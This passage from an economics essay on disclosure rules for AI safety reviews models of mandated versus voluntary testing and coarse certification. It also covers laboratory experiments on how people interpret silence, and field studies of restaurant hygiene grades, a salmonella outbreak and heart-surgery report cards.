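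Shavell's conclusion that a mandate gives the best possible result also assumes that the seller and the buyer are equally informed before the test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that a mandate no longer gives the best possible result if the seller already knows more, and that voluntary disclosure is then sometimes better. AI developers surely have some idea of how a test will turn out, but this can also work in the mandate's favor. If the developers that skip a test are mostly those that expect to do badly, outsiders will become suspicious of any developer without a result, which gives the others a reason to test.

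A regulator may gain by letting a firm test in private. In a model by Herresthal, a decision maker chooses whether to keep a product in use and has a stricter safety standard than the firm. If the decision maker leans toward keeping the product but disagrees strongly with the firm about safety, both do better when the firm can test unobserved and choose what to report. If they disagree only a little, private testing helps the firm and hurts the decision maker.

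For AI, a duty to publish would probably discourage only certain kinds of test. Developers cannot build competitive models without measuring what they can do, so the duty would hardly affect capability tests. Developers have less commercial need to count near misses during internal use or to look for signs that a model is fooling its monitors. Those searches mostly produce bad news, and a developer that had to publish the findings could search less.

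Liability for harm could in principle make the choice of disclosure rule unimportant. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Consumers in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model then don't need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them and its price already reflects the expected cost. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms therefore take enough care to avoid paying, and the trade-off between testing and publishing reappears. Strict liability would do less for AI than for bicycles, since victims often cannot show which system harmed them.

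### Effort moves to what the test measures

A developer that must publish one number has a reason to improve it even if other measures get worse. Dranove and Jin cite a model by Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat in which firms that must disclose one dimension of quality invest more in it and less in the others, which can leave consumers worse off.

Suppose that safety has two equally important parts, refusing dangerous requests and being honest with human monitors, and that the common test covers only refusals. If the two parts vary independently across developers, even a perfect test of refusals explains only half of the variance in overall safety. Developers then move staff from honesty to refusals. Every score goes up, but overall safety may not, and it falls if the staff were more useful working on honesty. If all developers eventually get full marks, the test explains none of the variance,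 and the remaining differences are all in honesty, for which nobody publishes results.

Voluntary testing has a similar bias, since developers prefer to work on whatever they plan to advertise. But different developers may advertise different things, whereas a common test pushes them all to work on the same things. A regulator can make it harder to train a model on the answers by keeping the test questions secret and changing them often, but developers will still know which subject the test covers.

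### Pass marks and exact scores

Many certifiers measure quality precisely but report only that a product passed. This usually wastes information under a mandate, but it can be the best policy in a voluntary scheme. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows this for a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public.

A middling firm gains little from an exact grade, because the grade reveals that it is middling. A plain pass groups it with the best firms, so it is willing to apply. The model assumes that firms know their own quality and that applying takes money and effort. The table shows the model's results when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and applying costs the equivalent of 40 points.

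| What the certifier reports | Who applies if joining is voluntary | Informativeness if voluntary | Informativeness if compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Firms above 80 | 49% | 100% |
| Pass or fail, with the mark at 50 | Firms above 50 | 75% | 75% |
| A pass from 40 to 80, and the exact score above 80 | Firms above 40 | 87% | 87% |

The best design depends on whether participation is voluntary and how much it costs to apply. Replacing exact scores with a pass mark raises informativeness from 49% to 75% in the voluntary scheme but lowers it from 100% to 75% in the compulsory one. If applying cost only 20 points, more firms would apply for exact scores, whose informativeness would rise to 94%, well above that of the pass mark.

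Real labels follow the same pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries. Only 5 of these gave exact grades or used more than a few levels, compared with all 5 of the compulsory labels. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use. The numbers are small, and governments may be more willing to require disclosure of things that are easy to measure.

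Pass-or-fail results in a compulsory scheme are especially uninformative if nearly everyone passes. If quality is spread evenly across firms, the results explain 75% of the variance in quality when half of firms pass, 27% when 90% pass, and 6% when 98% pass. Developers negotiating a common AI test would probably all prefer a pass mark they could reach. This could lead to an officially approved pooling equilibrium, in which every developer holds the same badge.

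### What a certifier gains by revealing little

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a certifier that wants to inform the public, but many certifiers want to make money. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) finds that a certifier with no competitors may profit most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

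The five developers from the lemons example show how a badge that tells buyers almost nothing can be so profitable. Suppose the developers have already paid their costs, and buyers would pay 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 for their systems if they could tell them apart. A single certifier sells a badge to any developer with a safety level of at least 10, which all five have. Buyers assume that a developer without the badge is the least safe, and pay it 12. They pay 36, the average, for a system with the badge. Each developer will therefore pay up to 24 for the badge, and the certifier collects 120. If it sold exact certificates at a flat fee instead, it could collect at most 54, by charging the best three developers 18 each.

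All five developers already buy the badge, and buyers learn nothing from it. A law requiring the badge would add no information, and it might let the certifier charge more because developers could no longer refuse to buy it. Buyers would still pay every developer the same price, based on average safety, so developers would gain little by taking more care.

Albano and Lizzeri, in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), find that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier gives them a stronger incentive to provide it than they would otherwise have, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

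More competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation in Lizzeri's model, but it also gives sellers more certifiers to shop among. Assigning certifiers to sellers stops the shopping and still leaves several certifiers in business. However, assignment does not make certifiers accurate, and a certifier with guaranteed customers may have little reason to improve.

Even a precise certificate can leave the public badly informed if its price keeps some sellers away. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2022) study sellers who do not know their own quality and can buy a test from a single certifier. Buyers cannot see which sellers have taken the test, so a seller can publish a good result or hide a bad one and appear untested. This option makes the test more attractive to sellers. The certifier therefore sets a fee at which some sellers remain untested, and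 this pricing creates the doubt that Dye described.

For a good whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and which is worth 60% as much to its seller as to buyers, their formulas give the following results. With an exact test, the certifier charges 24.5 and about 82% of sellers buy the test. Those with results above 30 publish them, and the published information explains 64% of the variance in quality. If a regulator makes the certifier use a blunter test, which gives the exact score above 60 and otherwise says only that the good is below 60, the certifier's most profitable charge is 20. All sellers then buy the test and publish their results, which explain 78% of the variance. The certifier would not choose the blunter test on its own, because it collects an average of 20 per seller either way but pays for fewer tests with the exact one.

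This argument for vague certificates has merit, but it applies to voluntary schemes. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a regulator chooses the test, the certifier sets the price, and sellers can refuse to be tested. If the law made every AI developer take the test and publish the result, a less precise test would not bring in any more developers. But the law would have to limit the fee, because a certifier without competitors could otherwise charge almost anything.

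Sellers may prefer an imprecise certifier. In Shapiro and Vu's model, two firms with equally good products must compete on price alone if certificates are accurate, but errors can make one product look better than the other. Accurate certificates are still more profitable if buyers care only about average quality, but some noise can raise profits if buyers especially dislike getting less than they expected. So even good developers might not press for a more accurate common test.

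### When few people understand the result

All these calculations assume that outsiders draw the right conclusions from what they see. In the 2026 model of AI quality by Zhang and colleagues, few users understand even a truthful certificate. With the earlier values of 10 for reliability and 3 for the delay, the reliable system looks better to the market as a whole only if more than 30% of users understand the certificate. A law that made every developer publish a long technical report might not change the share of users who understand. A common test with a short, comparable result could help more, even if it gave less information. If it raised the share from a quarter to a half, the reliable system's apparent advantage would rise from −0.5 to 2.

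Zhang and colleagues compare this with two policies that do not rely on users reading anything. Liability makes the error-prone system more expensive to sell, and a minimum standard bans it outright. In their model, a ban means both companies have to build a reliable system, so it is worthwhile if the value of reliability, minus the loss from delay and the extra running cost, is more than twice the fixed cost of building one. With an extra running cost of 2, the ban is worthwhile if the fixed cost is below 2.5 per user for each company. They think such standards suit uses like medicine, where errors are harmful and hard to detect, better than casual drafting.

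Once both companies in the model sell the reliable system, neither buys a certificate, because a certificate would no longer win customers from the other. Without certificates, outsiders cannot compare the companies' safety, but in this case there is no difference to detect. A minimum standard can therefore make informative claims less necessary if the regulator can recognize an unsafe system. With AI, the regulator would first have to get much of the knowledge needed to do so from the developers.

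## Laboratory experiments on silence and disclosure

Silence puts pressure on firms to disclose only if people treat it as bad news, which is hard to observe in a real market. A firm that says nothing may be counting on gullible customers, but it may also fear a lawsuit or have nothing to report. Experimenters can rule out these other explanations by making disclosure free and lying impossible, and by telling all participants that the sender, who plays the firm's role, has the information.

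### A game with one hidden number

Jin and colleagues ran a disclosure experiment with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired participants anonymously and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. Both players knew that all five numbers were equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number, in steps of a half.

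The receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess, about 90 for missing by one and 57 for missing by two. The sender's pay depended only on the guess, with 110 points for a guess of 5, about 57 for a guess of 3 and a loss of 29 for a guess of 1. Senders therefore wanted receivers to guess high, even when a high guess was wrong. Participants earned $26.60 on average.

If everyone reasons as the theory of unraveling assumes, senders report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. The table compares this prediction with how participants behaved when they learned the true number after each round and when they were told nothing.

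| | Prediction | No feedback | Feedback after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 5 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | Any share | 11% | 11% |
| Average guess after silence | 1 | 2.26 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1 | 1.77 | 1.68 |

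Unraveling started with the highest numbers, as predicted, but stalled at 2. Without feedback, receivers who heard nothing guessed more than 2 on average, so a sender with a 2 had nothing to gain by reporting it. Senders seemed to know this. When the researchers asked at the end what receivers had guessed after silence, people who had always been senders said 2.27 on average, close to the true figure of 2.24.

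Receivers understood senders less well. Without feedback, they thought about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had. They therefore overestimated how often silent senders had middling numbers. In two of the three groups, people switched between roles at random, so many of the senders who exploited gullible receivers were gullible themselves as receivers a few rounds later.

Silence was still informative. Across all the rounds, 83% of silent senders had a 1 or a 2. A receiver who interpreted every silence correctly could have explained about 83% of the variance in the numbers, compared with 100% under full unraveling. Using the receivers' actual average guess after silence lowers this only to about 80%. So senders' silence caused most of the information loss, and silence was worthwhile for senders because receivers were gullible.

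### Confusion, generosity and naive inference

Receivers may guess too high after silence for reasons other than naivety. Some may not have understood the game, and others may have felt sorry for a sender who would lose money if they guessed 1. To measure both effects, Jin and colleagues looked at the rounds in which the sender had reported the number, so that the receiver had nothing to infer. Most receivers repeated the number, but the average guess after a report of 1 was between 1.25 and 1.53, depending on the group.

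In the group with fixed roles and no feedback, the researchers set aside five of the 57 receivers, who were usually wrong even when given the answer. They estimated that about 11% of the remaining receivers' guesses were random and 3% were generous. Random guesses average 3, so at these rates confusion and generosity together would raise the average guess after silence by about 0.2, or by about 0.3 if the five excluded receivers also guessed at random. The average guess was actually too high by 0.51, which leaves about 0.2 for naive inference even with the higher estimate.

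The researchers' own statistical comparison makes naivety look more important than that. Adding it to their model cuts the average prediction error in this group from 1.2 to 0.1, but without it the model makes the same predictions for hidden numbers as for reported ones, as if receivers could see the number. Their estimate of how naive receivers were is also very imprecise, partly because guesses came in half steps. It puts receivers' beliefs in this group between 4% and 59% of the way from a correct reading of silence to one that ignores it. Individuals mostly fell near one extreme or the other.

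Other checks support the conclusion that some receivers were naive. Jin and colleagues repeated the game with 212 people at New York University, whose guesses after silence were too high by 0.45, compared with 0.48 in the matching Harvard sessions. To test whether receivers guessed high out of generosity to the sender, they had 26 of the New York participants guess again with a computer as the sender. The guesses rose slightly instead of falling, though the change was not statistically significant. Risk aversion would hardly matter either, since it raises the best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67 in their example.

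Higher stakes did not clearly help receivers. In an extra round that paid ten times as much, they lost 9% of the best expected payoff by guessing badly, compared with 11% in the ordinary rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What feedback taught

Participants in the feedback group saw the true number, the receiver's guess and their own pay after every round. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers' guesses after silence averaged 1.50, while the true average was 1.46. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high after a silence tended to guess lower the next time. As receivers became more skeptical, senders with a 2 began to gain by reporting it, and two thirds of them did so in the last five rounds.

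Without feedback, receivers learned little from experience. In the last 15 rounds, participants who played only the receiver role guessed an average of 2.18 after silence, when the true average was 1.59. The gap had grown slightly since the first 15 rounds, because senders with middling numbers had become a little more likely to report them and receivers had not fully adjusted.

General statistics did not substitute for immediate feedback. After round 45, the researchers showed both groups with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Receivers could have used this to calculate the average hidden number exactly, but their guesses after silence did not improve over the next five rounds. The guesses rose slightly, from 2.13 to 2.17 in the group without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 in the group with it, though neither change was statistically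 significant. Jin and colleagues had reported in 2015 that such statistics did help receivers, so the evidence on general statistics is less settled than the evidence on immediate feedback.

If the later result is right, an annual report on how many AI developers publish their test results would probably not make customers much more suspicious of those that don't. Showing customers, case by case, what a developer had withheld might work better. A regulator could do this by releasing withheld results after a delay.

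### Why earlier asset markets did unravel

Earlier experiments had come closer to the theory, according to Jin and colleagues' review. In an experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), sellers decided whether to reveal the quality of an asset before buyers bid for it at auction. Both the quality of the undisclosed assets and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) compared reports that had to be true with *cheap talk*, meaning claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. When reports had to be true, disclosure converged on the unraveling prediction.

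Buyers in these experiments set prices, while Jin and colleagues' receivers only guessed a number. In the 1989 auctions, buyers also competed. Competition alone should not make prices reflect more skepticism, because the highest bidder sets the price and is likely to be the most gullible buyer when the asset is undisclosed. The prices probably unraveled because buyers learned from overpaying. In the 1999 experiment, the buyer named a price and the seller could refuse it, which may have helped buyers think about why a silent seller would accept a generous offer.

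Jin and colleagues argue that auctions make the theory harder to test because bidding habits can also affect what sellers disclose. Their own game isolates how people interpret silence, but it leaves out market forces that might correct mistakes. Some outsiders who deal with AI developers face these forces. For example, an investor who overvalues a secretive company loses money, and more skeptical investors can bet against the company. A hospital buying software has no skeptical investors to correct its judgment.

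### Partial information can reduce disclosure

AI developers are seldom simply silent or open, and outsiders have other sources of information as well. Experiments have begun to study these cases.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had either one or two attributes to disclose. Senders with two disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. If the same is true of readers of system cards, a developer that publishes a good score for refusing dangerous requests can leave out its score for honesty without losing much trust. In another experiment, by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011, cited by Jin and colleagues), senders with middling news sometimes used vague messages, and receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them.

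In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's private information. When the signal was more favorable, senders disclosed less often and receivers who heard nothing from them guessed higher. The signal could leave receivers less informed than they would have been without it. This loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, because the signal was then strong enough to change receivers' beliefs but too noisy to replace the information senders had stopped disclosing.

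A noisy common test of AI safety could have the same effect. The earlier example of such a test assumed that outsiders interpret silence correctly. If some of them are naive, a lucky score protects a developer even more than in that example.

### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei and colleagues studied the buyer's side of an AI market. Their 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions about whether pictures of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Participants earned 30 coins for a correct answer and learned after each decision whether it was correct. The pool of systems was renewed every time, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

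Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones, so a low score always meant a bad system. One group also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, and the two scores together showed which systems were good and which were bad.

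Erlei and colleagues compared participants with a Bayesian buyer, who draws the correct conclusion from each score and hands over a decision whenever this raises expected earnings. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. The table shows what such a buyer would do and how much more or less each group earned per ten decisions than the group with three bad systems and no information. The earnings are adjusted for differences between participants, such as familiarity with the tasks.

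| Bad systems in ten | Information shown | Informativeness | Chance that the best available choice of system is right | What a Bayesian buyer does | Difference in earnings (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0% | 68% | Uses AI | 0 |
| 3 | Accuracy | 58% | 81% | Uses AI | +36 |
| 6 | None | 0% | 45% | Decides alone | −39 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 44% | 65% | Uses AI | −14 |
| 9 | None | 0% | 23% | Decides alone | −58 |
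| 9 | Accuracy | 17% | 34% | Decides alone | −51 |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 100% | 90% | Uses AI | +35 |

The accuracy score did not significantly change how often participants used AI. Across the conditions with and without the score, they handed 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They adjusted far less than a Bayesian buyer, who would have gone from always using AI in the best market to never using it in the worst. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time.

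The score helped participants choose better systems. It clearly raised earnings when three or six systems were bad, and made up for about two thirds of the earnings participants lost when the number of bad systems rose from three to six. With nine bad systems, its benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

Much of this decline occurs because a high score is less informative when more systems are bad, regardless of how well people understand scores. When three systems are bad, one of the eight with a high score is bad, but when nine are bad, three of the four with a high score are. The same label therefore explains 58% of the variance in quality in the best market and 17% in the worst. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants also used the score less well in the worst market, and report that people there chose bad systems 55 percentage points too often. That figure cannot be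 right if the comparison is with a random choice among the high-scoring systems, because 75% of those are bad and the excess could be at most 25 points.

Even participants with full information handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them about 147 coins each over the 30 decisions. They may have overestimated their own ability, distrusted AI or preferred to decide for themselves, but the experiment was not designed to find out which. This group had only 30 people.

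No participants played the sellers in this experiment. Nobody chose whether to publish a score, prices were fixed, and no system could leave the market, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure unravels or good sellers leave. It is closer to a test of a mandate requiring every system to show the same imperfect label. Such a label can help buyers considerably even when it doesn't make them use AI more often.

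### From students to regulators and corporate buyers

Unlike the receivers in these experiments, regulators and large companies can ask a developer directly for a missing result, hire someone to interpret the answer, and refuse to approve or buy the product if no answer comes. They also deal with the same few developers for years, whereas senders in the experiments were anonymous. Professionals are therefore probably more skeptical of silence than undergraduates are, although none of these experiments tested professionals. The results apply more directly to consumers and small businesses.

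In other ways, the laboratory made skepticism easy. Receivers knew that the worst possible number was 1, that each number was equally likely and that the sender had seen the number. Outsiders cannot be sure how dangerous an AI system might be or whether its developer has run a particular test. If many people misread silence even when they know these things, they are unlikely to do better when they have to guess.

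The biggest difference between these experiments and the market for AI systems is probably feedback. Jin and colleagues' receivers needed dozens of rounds, with the truth revealed after each one, before they interpreted silence correctly. Someone who buys an AI system from a developer that withheld a safety result may never learn what the result was, and a year without an accident is almost no evidence of what it was. Outsiders are therefore closer to the groups that had no feedback and hardly learned. What they learn from one product also may not apply to the next, because AI developers change both their models and their tests every few months. In an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018), people had trouble applying what they had learned about disclosure when the number of possible values changed.

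## Field studies of voluntary and compulsory disclosure

The most useful field studies come from markets where someone measures every firm whether or not it publishes the result, or where a law later made the silent firms publish. Elsewhere, a firm that hides its quality from customers usually hides it from economists too, whereas a laboratory experimenter knows the number that a silent sender is hiding.

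Field studies of disclosure can measure whether firms disclosed more, whether customers made better choices, and whether products improved. More disclosure does not guarantee the other two, because customers may ignore what firms publish and firms may raise a published score without improving the product. Few studies measure all three outcomes, and advocates of disclosure laws have often taken evidence of one as evidence of another.

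### Salad dressings without labels

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, many American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition facts on a package. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of salad dressings by Mathios (2000), in which many low-fat dressings had a label, most of the fattier ones did not, and the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat. A shopper who knew this could infer that an unlabeled dressing was probably fatty, but not how fatty.

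Disclosure had started with the best products and then stopped, much as it did in the laboratory. Companies had already labeled many of the low-fat brands as such, so a compulsory label adds the most information about the products they had not labeled. Bederson and colleagues write that voluntary disclosure was also incomplete for SUV rollover risk, toxic pollution and medical mistakes, and that it typically stays incomplete until a government requires disclosure or threatens to.

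### Restaurants that could decline a grade

Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, inspects every restaurant twice a year without warning. In October 2011 it began offering restaurants letter grades from A to D. The inspector asks on arrival whether the manager wants a grade. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade on its website and gives the restaurant a card, which it doesn't have to display. If the manager declines, the website lists the restaurant as "not participating".

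These conditions are unusually favorable to unraveling. Disclosure is free, the county does the measuring, and nobody can lie. Diners can even work out a missing grade, because the county posts every violation and the grading rules online. Bederson and colleagues did this for the restaurants that had declined to disclose, using about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013.

Managers accepted a grade in only 58% of the inspections. The table shows what they chose at each restaurant's most recent one.

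| Result of the inspection | Share of restaurants that accepted a grade |
|---|---|
| A, with no violations | 60% |
| A, with one to three minor violations | 67% |
| B | 45% |
| C or D | 27% |

Declining a grade was only a weak sign that a restaurant would have missed an A. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have earned an A, and the study's figures imply that about 70% of those that accepted a grade got an A. Knowing only whether a restaurant took part therefore explains about 4% of the variance in whether it earned an A. Adding the posted grades raises this to about 56%, and a diner could work out the rest with one more click and some arithmetic.

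The cleanest restaurants were less likely to accept a grade than those with a few minor violations. Bederson and colleagues think this is countersignaling by restaurants that already had a good reputation. They found that among A restaurants listed on Yelp, a customer review website, 46% of those that declined a grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with 22.5% of those that accepted. Among B restaurants, popularity made no significant difference. If popular restaurants had declined simply because customers already knew them, popular B restaurants should have declined more often too.

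Managers had to decide before the inspection began, so some may have declined for fear of a bad result. But restaurants with erratic records were no less likely to accept, after the researchers controlled for their average record. Restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were more likely to accept again, which does not fit well with the idea that restaurants declined to protect an existing A.

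Countersignaling plausibly explains the seven-percentage-point gap between the two kinds of A restaurant, but not why a third of those with minor violations did not disclose their grade, although they had the most to gain from an A. Bederson and colleagues suggest that the manager may have been out when the inspector arrived, or that declining was easier, but they leave the question open. Perhaps the grades did not bring in many customers. Local newspapers covered the scheme only around its launch, and the restaurants inspected in its first three months were still somewhat more likely to accept a grade later, at 58% against 52%.

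Restaurants may have been more selective about disclosing their grades where customers would see them. A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighborhood and found a card on display in seven, all with an A. Six others had a B or C on the county's website, and none displayed it. The sample is tiny and does not represent the county, but the website alone would not have shown this pattern.

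The study did not measure whether diners made better choices. Hygiene violations per inspection fell from between 1.5 and 2 to about 1, but the decline started in 2007 and did not visibly speed up when grading began.

### Compulsory grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants in January 1998. Restaurants outside the county's 88 cities had to post their grades immediately. Inside a city, posting was voluntary until the city passed a law requiring it, and most of the large cities did so within a year.

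*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that after restaurants had to post hygiene grades, their inspection scores rose, diners' demand responded to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. If all of this is right, compulsory disclosure improved both choices and quality. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

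Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding. While designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they realized that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. To find out why such a drop had been detectable in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected reports of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, going back to 1964.

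Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California just before that period. Its main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Northern California escaped the outbreak, so it had no similar decline in cases afterwards. Orange County, which borders Los Angeles and did not grade restaurants, is a better comparison.

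| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, so a sound method should have shown no effect. Instead, it showed a 24% to 27% fall in admissions, the same range as for Los Angeles.

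The method had a second flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a further comparison. They assumed that admissions for these disorders and for foodborne illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but admissions for the other disorders were rising there while those for foodborne illness were falling. Letting the trends differ reduces the estimated effect of compulsory posting from 27% to 18%, even with the rest of California still as the comparison. With Southern California as the comparison instead, the effect disappears.

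Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article of the same title, that the decline in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California was real. They acknowledged that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which they argued might be because the grades had also improved hygiene in neighboring counties. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie also accepted that estimates are more trustworthy when the two kinds of illness can follow separate trends.

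Handan-Nader and Ho find the spillover explanation implausible. The benefit would have had to reach ten counties, including San Diego, 120 miles from Los Angeles. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants and inspected each only once or twice a year, so the grades would have appeared gradually, and any benefit should have shown up there first. But applying Jin and Leslie's method shows a drop of the same size across the region in the first three months of 1998. Spillovers would also undermine the original study, because it used neighboring areas as a comparison.

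The outbreak is a much better explanation, but the grades may still have affected illness. With Southern California as the comparison, the best estimate of the effect of compulsory posting is zero, but the margin of error is nearly 20% in either direction, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and demand, so those still stand. But a higher inspection score is weaker evidence of a cleaner kitchen once a letter grade depends on it. Jin and Leslie themselves noticed that scores bunched suspiciously at the threshold for an A after the grades were introduced. Los Angeles inspectors score restaurants out of 100, but restaurants post only a letter in the window. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, points out that this gives people a strong reason to manipulate a score just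 short of a higher grade. Posting the exact score would weaken that reason, since one extra point would matter about as much anywhere on the scale.

The Los Angeles data also cannot show whether compulsory posting worked better than voluntary posting. Jin and Leslie found a similar drop in illness under both, though many advocates cited their study as support for a mandate. Most large cities made posting compulsory so quickly that comparing the two rules mostly means comparing roughly 1998 with roughly 1999, while an outbreak was fading.

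### Heart surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on hospitals and doctors. Heart surgeons can lower their published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients a year, 80 with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk. If all of them have the operation, 2.8% will die on average. Turning away half of the high-risk patients lowers the rate to 2%, and turning away all of them lowers it to 1%. The surgeon's skill is the same in each case, and some of the rejected patients may have needed the operation most.

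A statistician can adjust the death rate for how sick the patients were, but only as far as the records show it. Suppose the 20 high-risk patients look alike in the records, but the surgeon can tell that ten have a 5% risk and ten a 15% risk. A surgeon who operates only on the first ten will lose half as many as the adjustment predicts, and will look twice as good with high-risk patients as an equally skilled colleague who operates on all 20.

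Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied the heart-surgery report cards in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) and concluded, in Ho and colleagues' summary, that the cards made society worse off because of this kind of selection. The harm occurred even though the states had achieved full disclosure of a real outcome, which is more than most AI disclosure laws attempt.

Selection would matter less if the cards had helped patients choose much better hospitals, but Dranove and Jin note that most people do not know hospital report cards exist, although newspaper coverage seems to help. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which nursing home report cards led patients to choose higher-rated homes, but only minimally. In another study, school grades affected house prices in the short term, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much by chance.

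Chance is also a serious problem when comparing hospitals, because deaths are rare. Suppose that hospitals' true death rates for an operation are spread evenly between 2% and 4%. If each hospital performs 200 operations a year, differences in true death rates account for only about 19% of the variance in published rates, and luck accounts for the rest. With 2,000 operations each, true differences would account for about 70%.

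Average scores can also divert effort from the people who most need it. According to Dranove and Jin, Glazer and colleagues argue that rating a health plan by its members' average satisfaction gives the plan a reason to improve preventive care, which most members use, and to spend little on cancer care, which few use. The proposed remedy is to give some members' answers more weight. An average score for AI safety would have the same weakness, since the worst harms come from a tiny share of uses.

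### How far AI resembles these markets

AI developers, like restaurants, sell the same service to the same customers repeatedly, and there are some standard measures, such as public benchmarks. The comparison is therefore fairly close for everyday reliability. A customer who sees a poor score can try another system next month and notice whether it makes fewer mistakes.

Severe AI harms differ from the restaurant case in two ways. Maricopa's inspectors apply one checklist to every kitchen, guided by decades of research on food poisoning, and AI has no checklist with that kind of support. Food poisoning also mostly affects people who chose the restaurant, whereas AI can harm people who never used it.

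Maricopa shows that outsiders should not rely on silence to reveal which firms are unsafe. Restaurants there often kept quiet, and for so many different reasons that outsiders could infer little about hygiene from their silence, even though disclosure was free and the county had inspected every kitchen. AI developers have more reasons to keep quiet than restaurants do, and nobody measures the safety of every developer. But a few large companies get far more scrutiny than thousands of restaurants do, so outsiders are more likely to notice when one refuses to publish a result.

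Developers could also be selective about their customers, as the heart surgeons were about their patients. If a law made developers publish the number of serious incidents per million uses, the easiest way to improve the figure might be to drop risky customers, such as hospitals or security researchers. That could improve safety if the system was not fit for their work, but it could also send them to a less careful developer while the published figures improved.

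The small number of developers would make any law hard to evaluate. Maricopa had nearly 20,000 establishments to study, and Los Angeles had neighboring counties for comparison. A national AI law would apply to all the country's large developers at once, while their models, safeguards and customers were also changing. If incidents then fell, nobody could be confident that the law was the reason.

In Los Angeles, two more years of hospital data from before the grades would have been enough to reveal the problem, and those data already existed when Jin and Leslie did their study. Governments have no comparable record of AI incidents. To learn whether a disclosure rule makes AI safer, a regulator would have to start counting incidents, using a fixed definition, well before the rule takes effect.

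## Field studies of certifiers and industry safety programs

The restaurant inspectors in Phoenix and Los Angeles worked for the county and visited every kitchen. In most safety schemes, by contrast, firms decide whether to join, and they often write the rules and pay the certifier. An outsider judging a seal therefore has to consider what kind of firm wanted it and what the certifier gained by granting it.

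### A privacy seal that dubious websites bought

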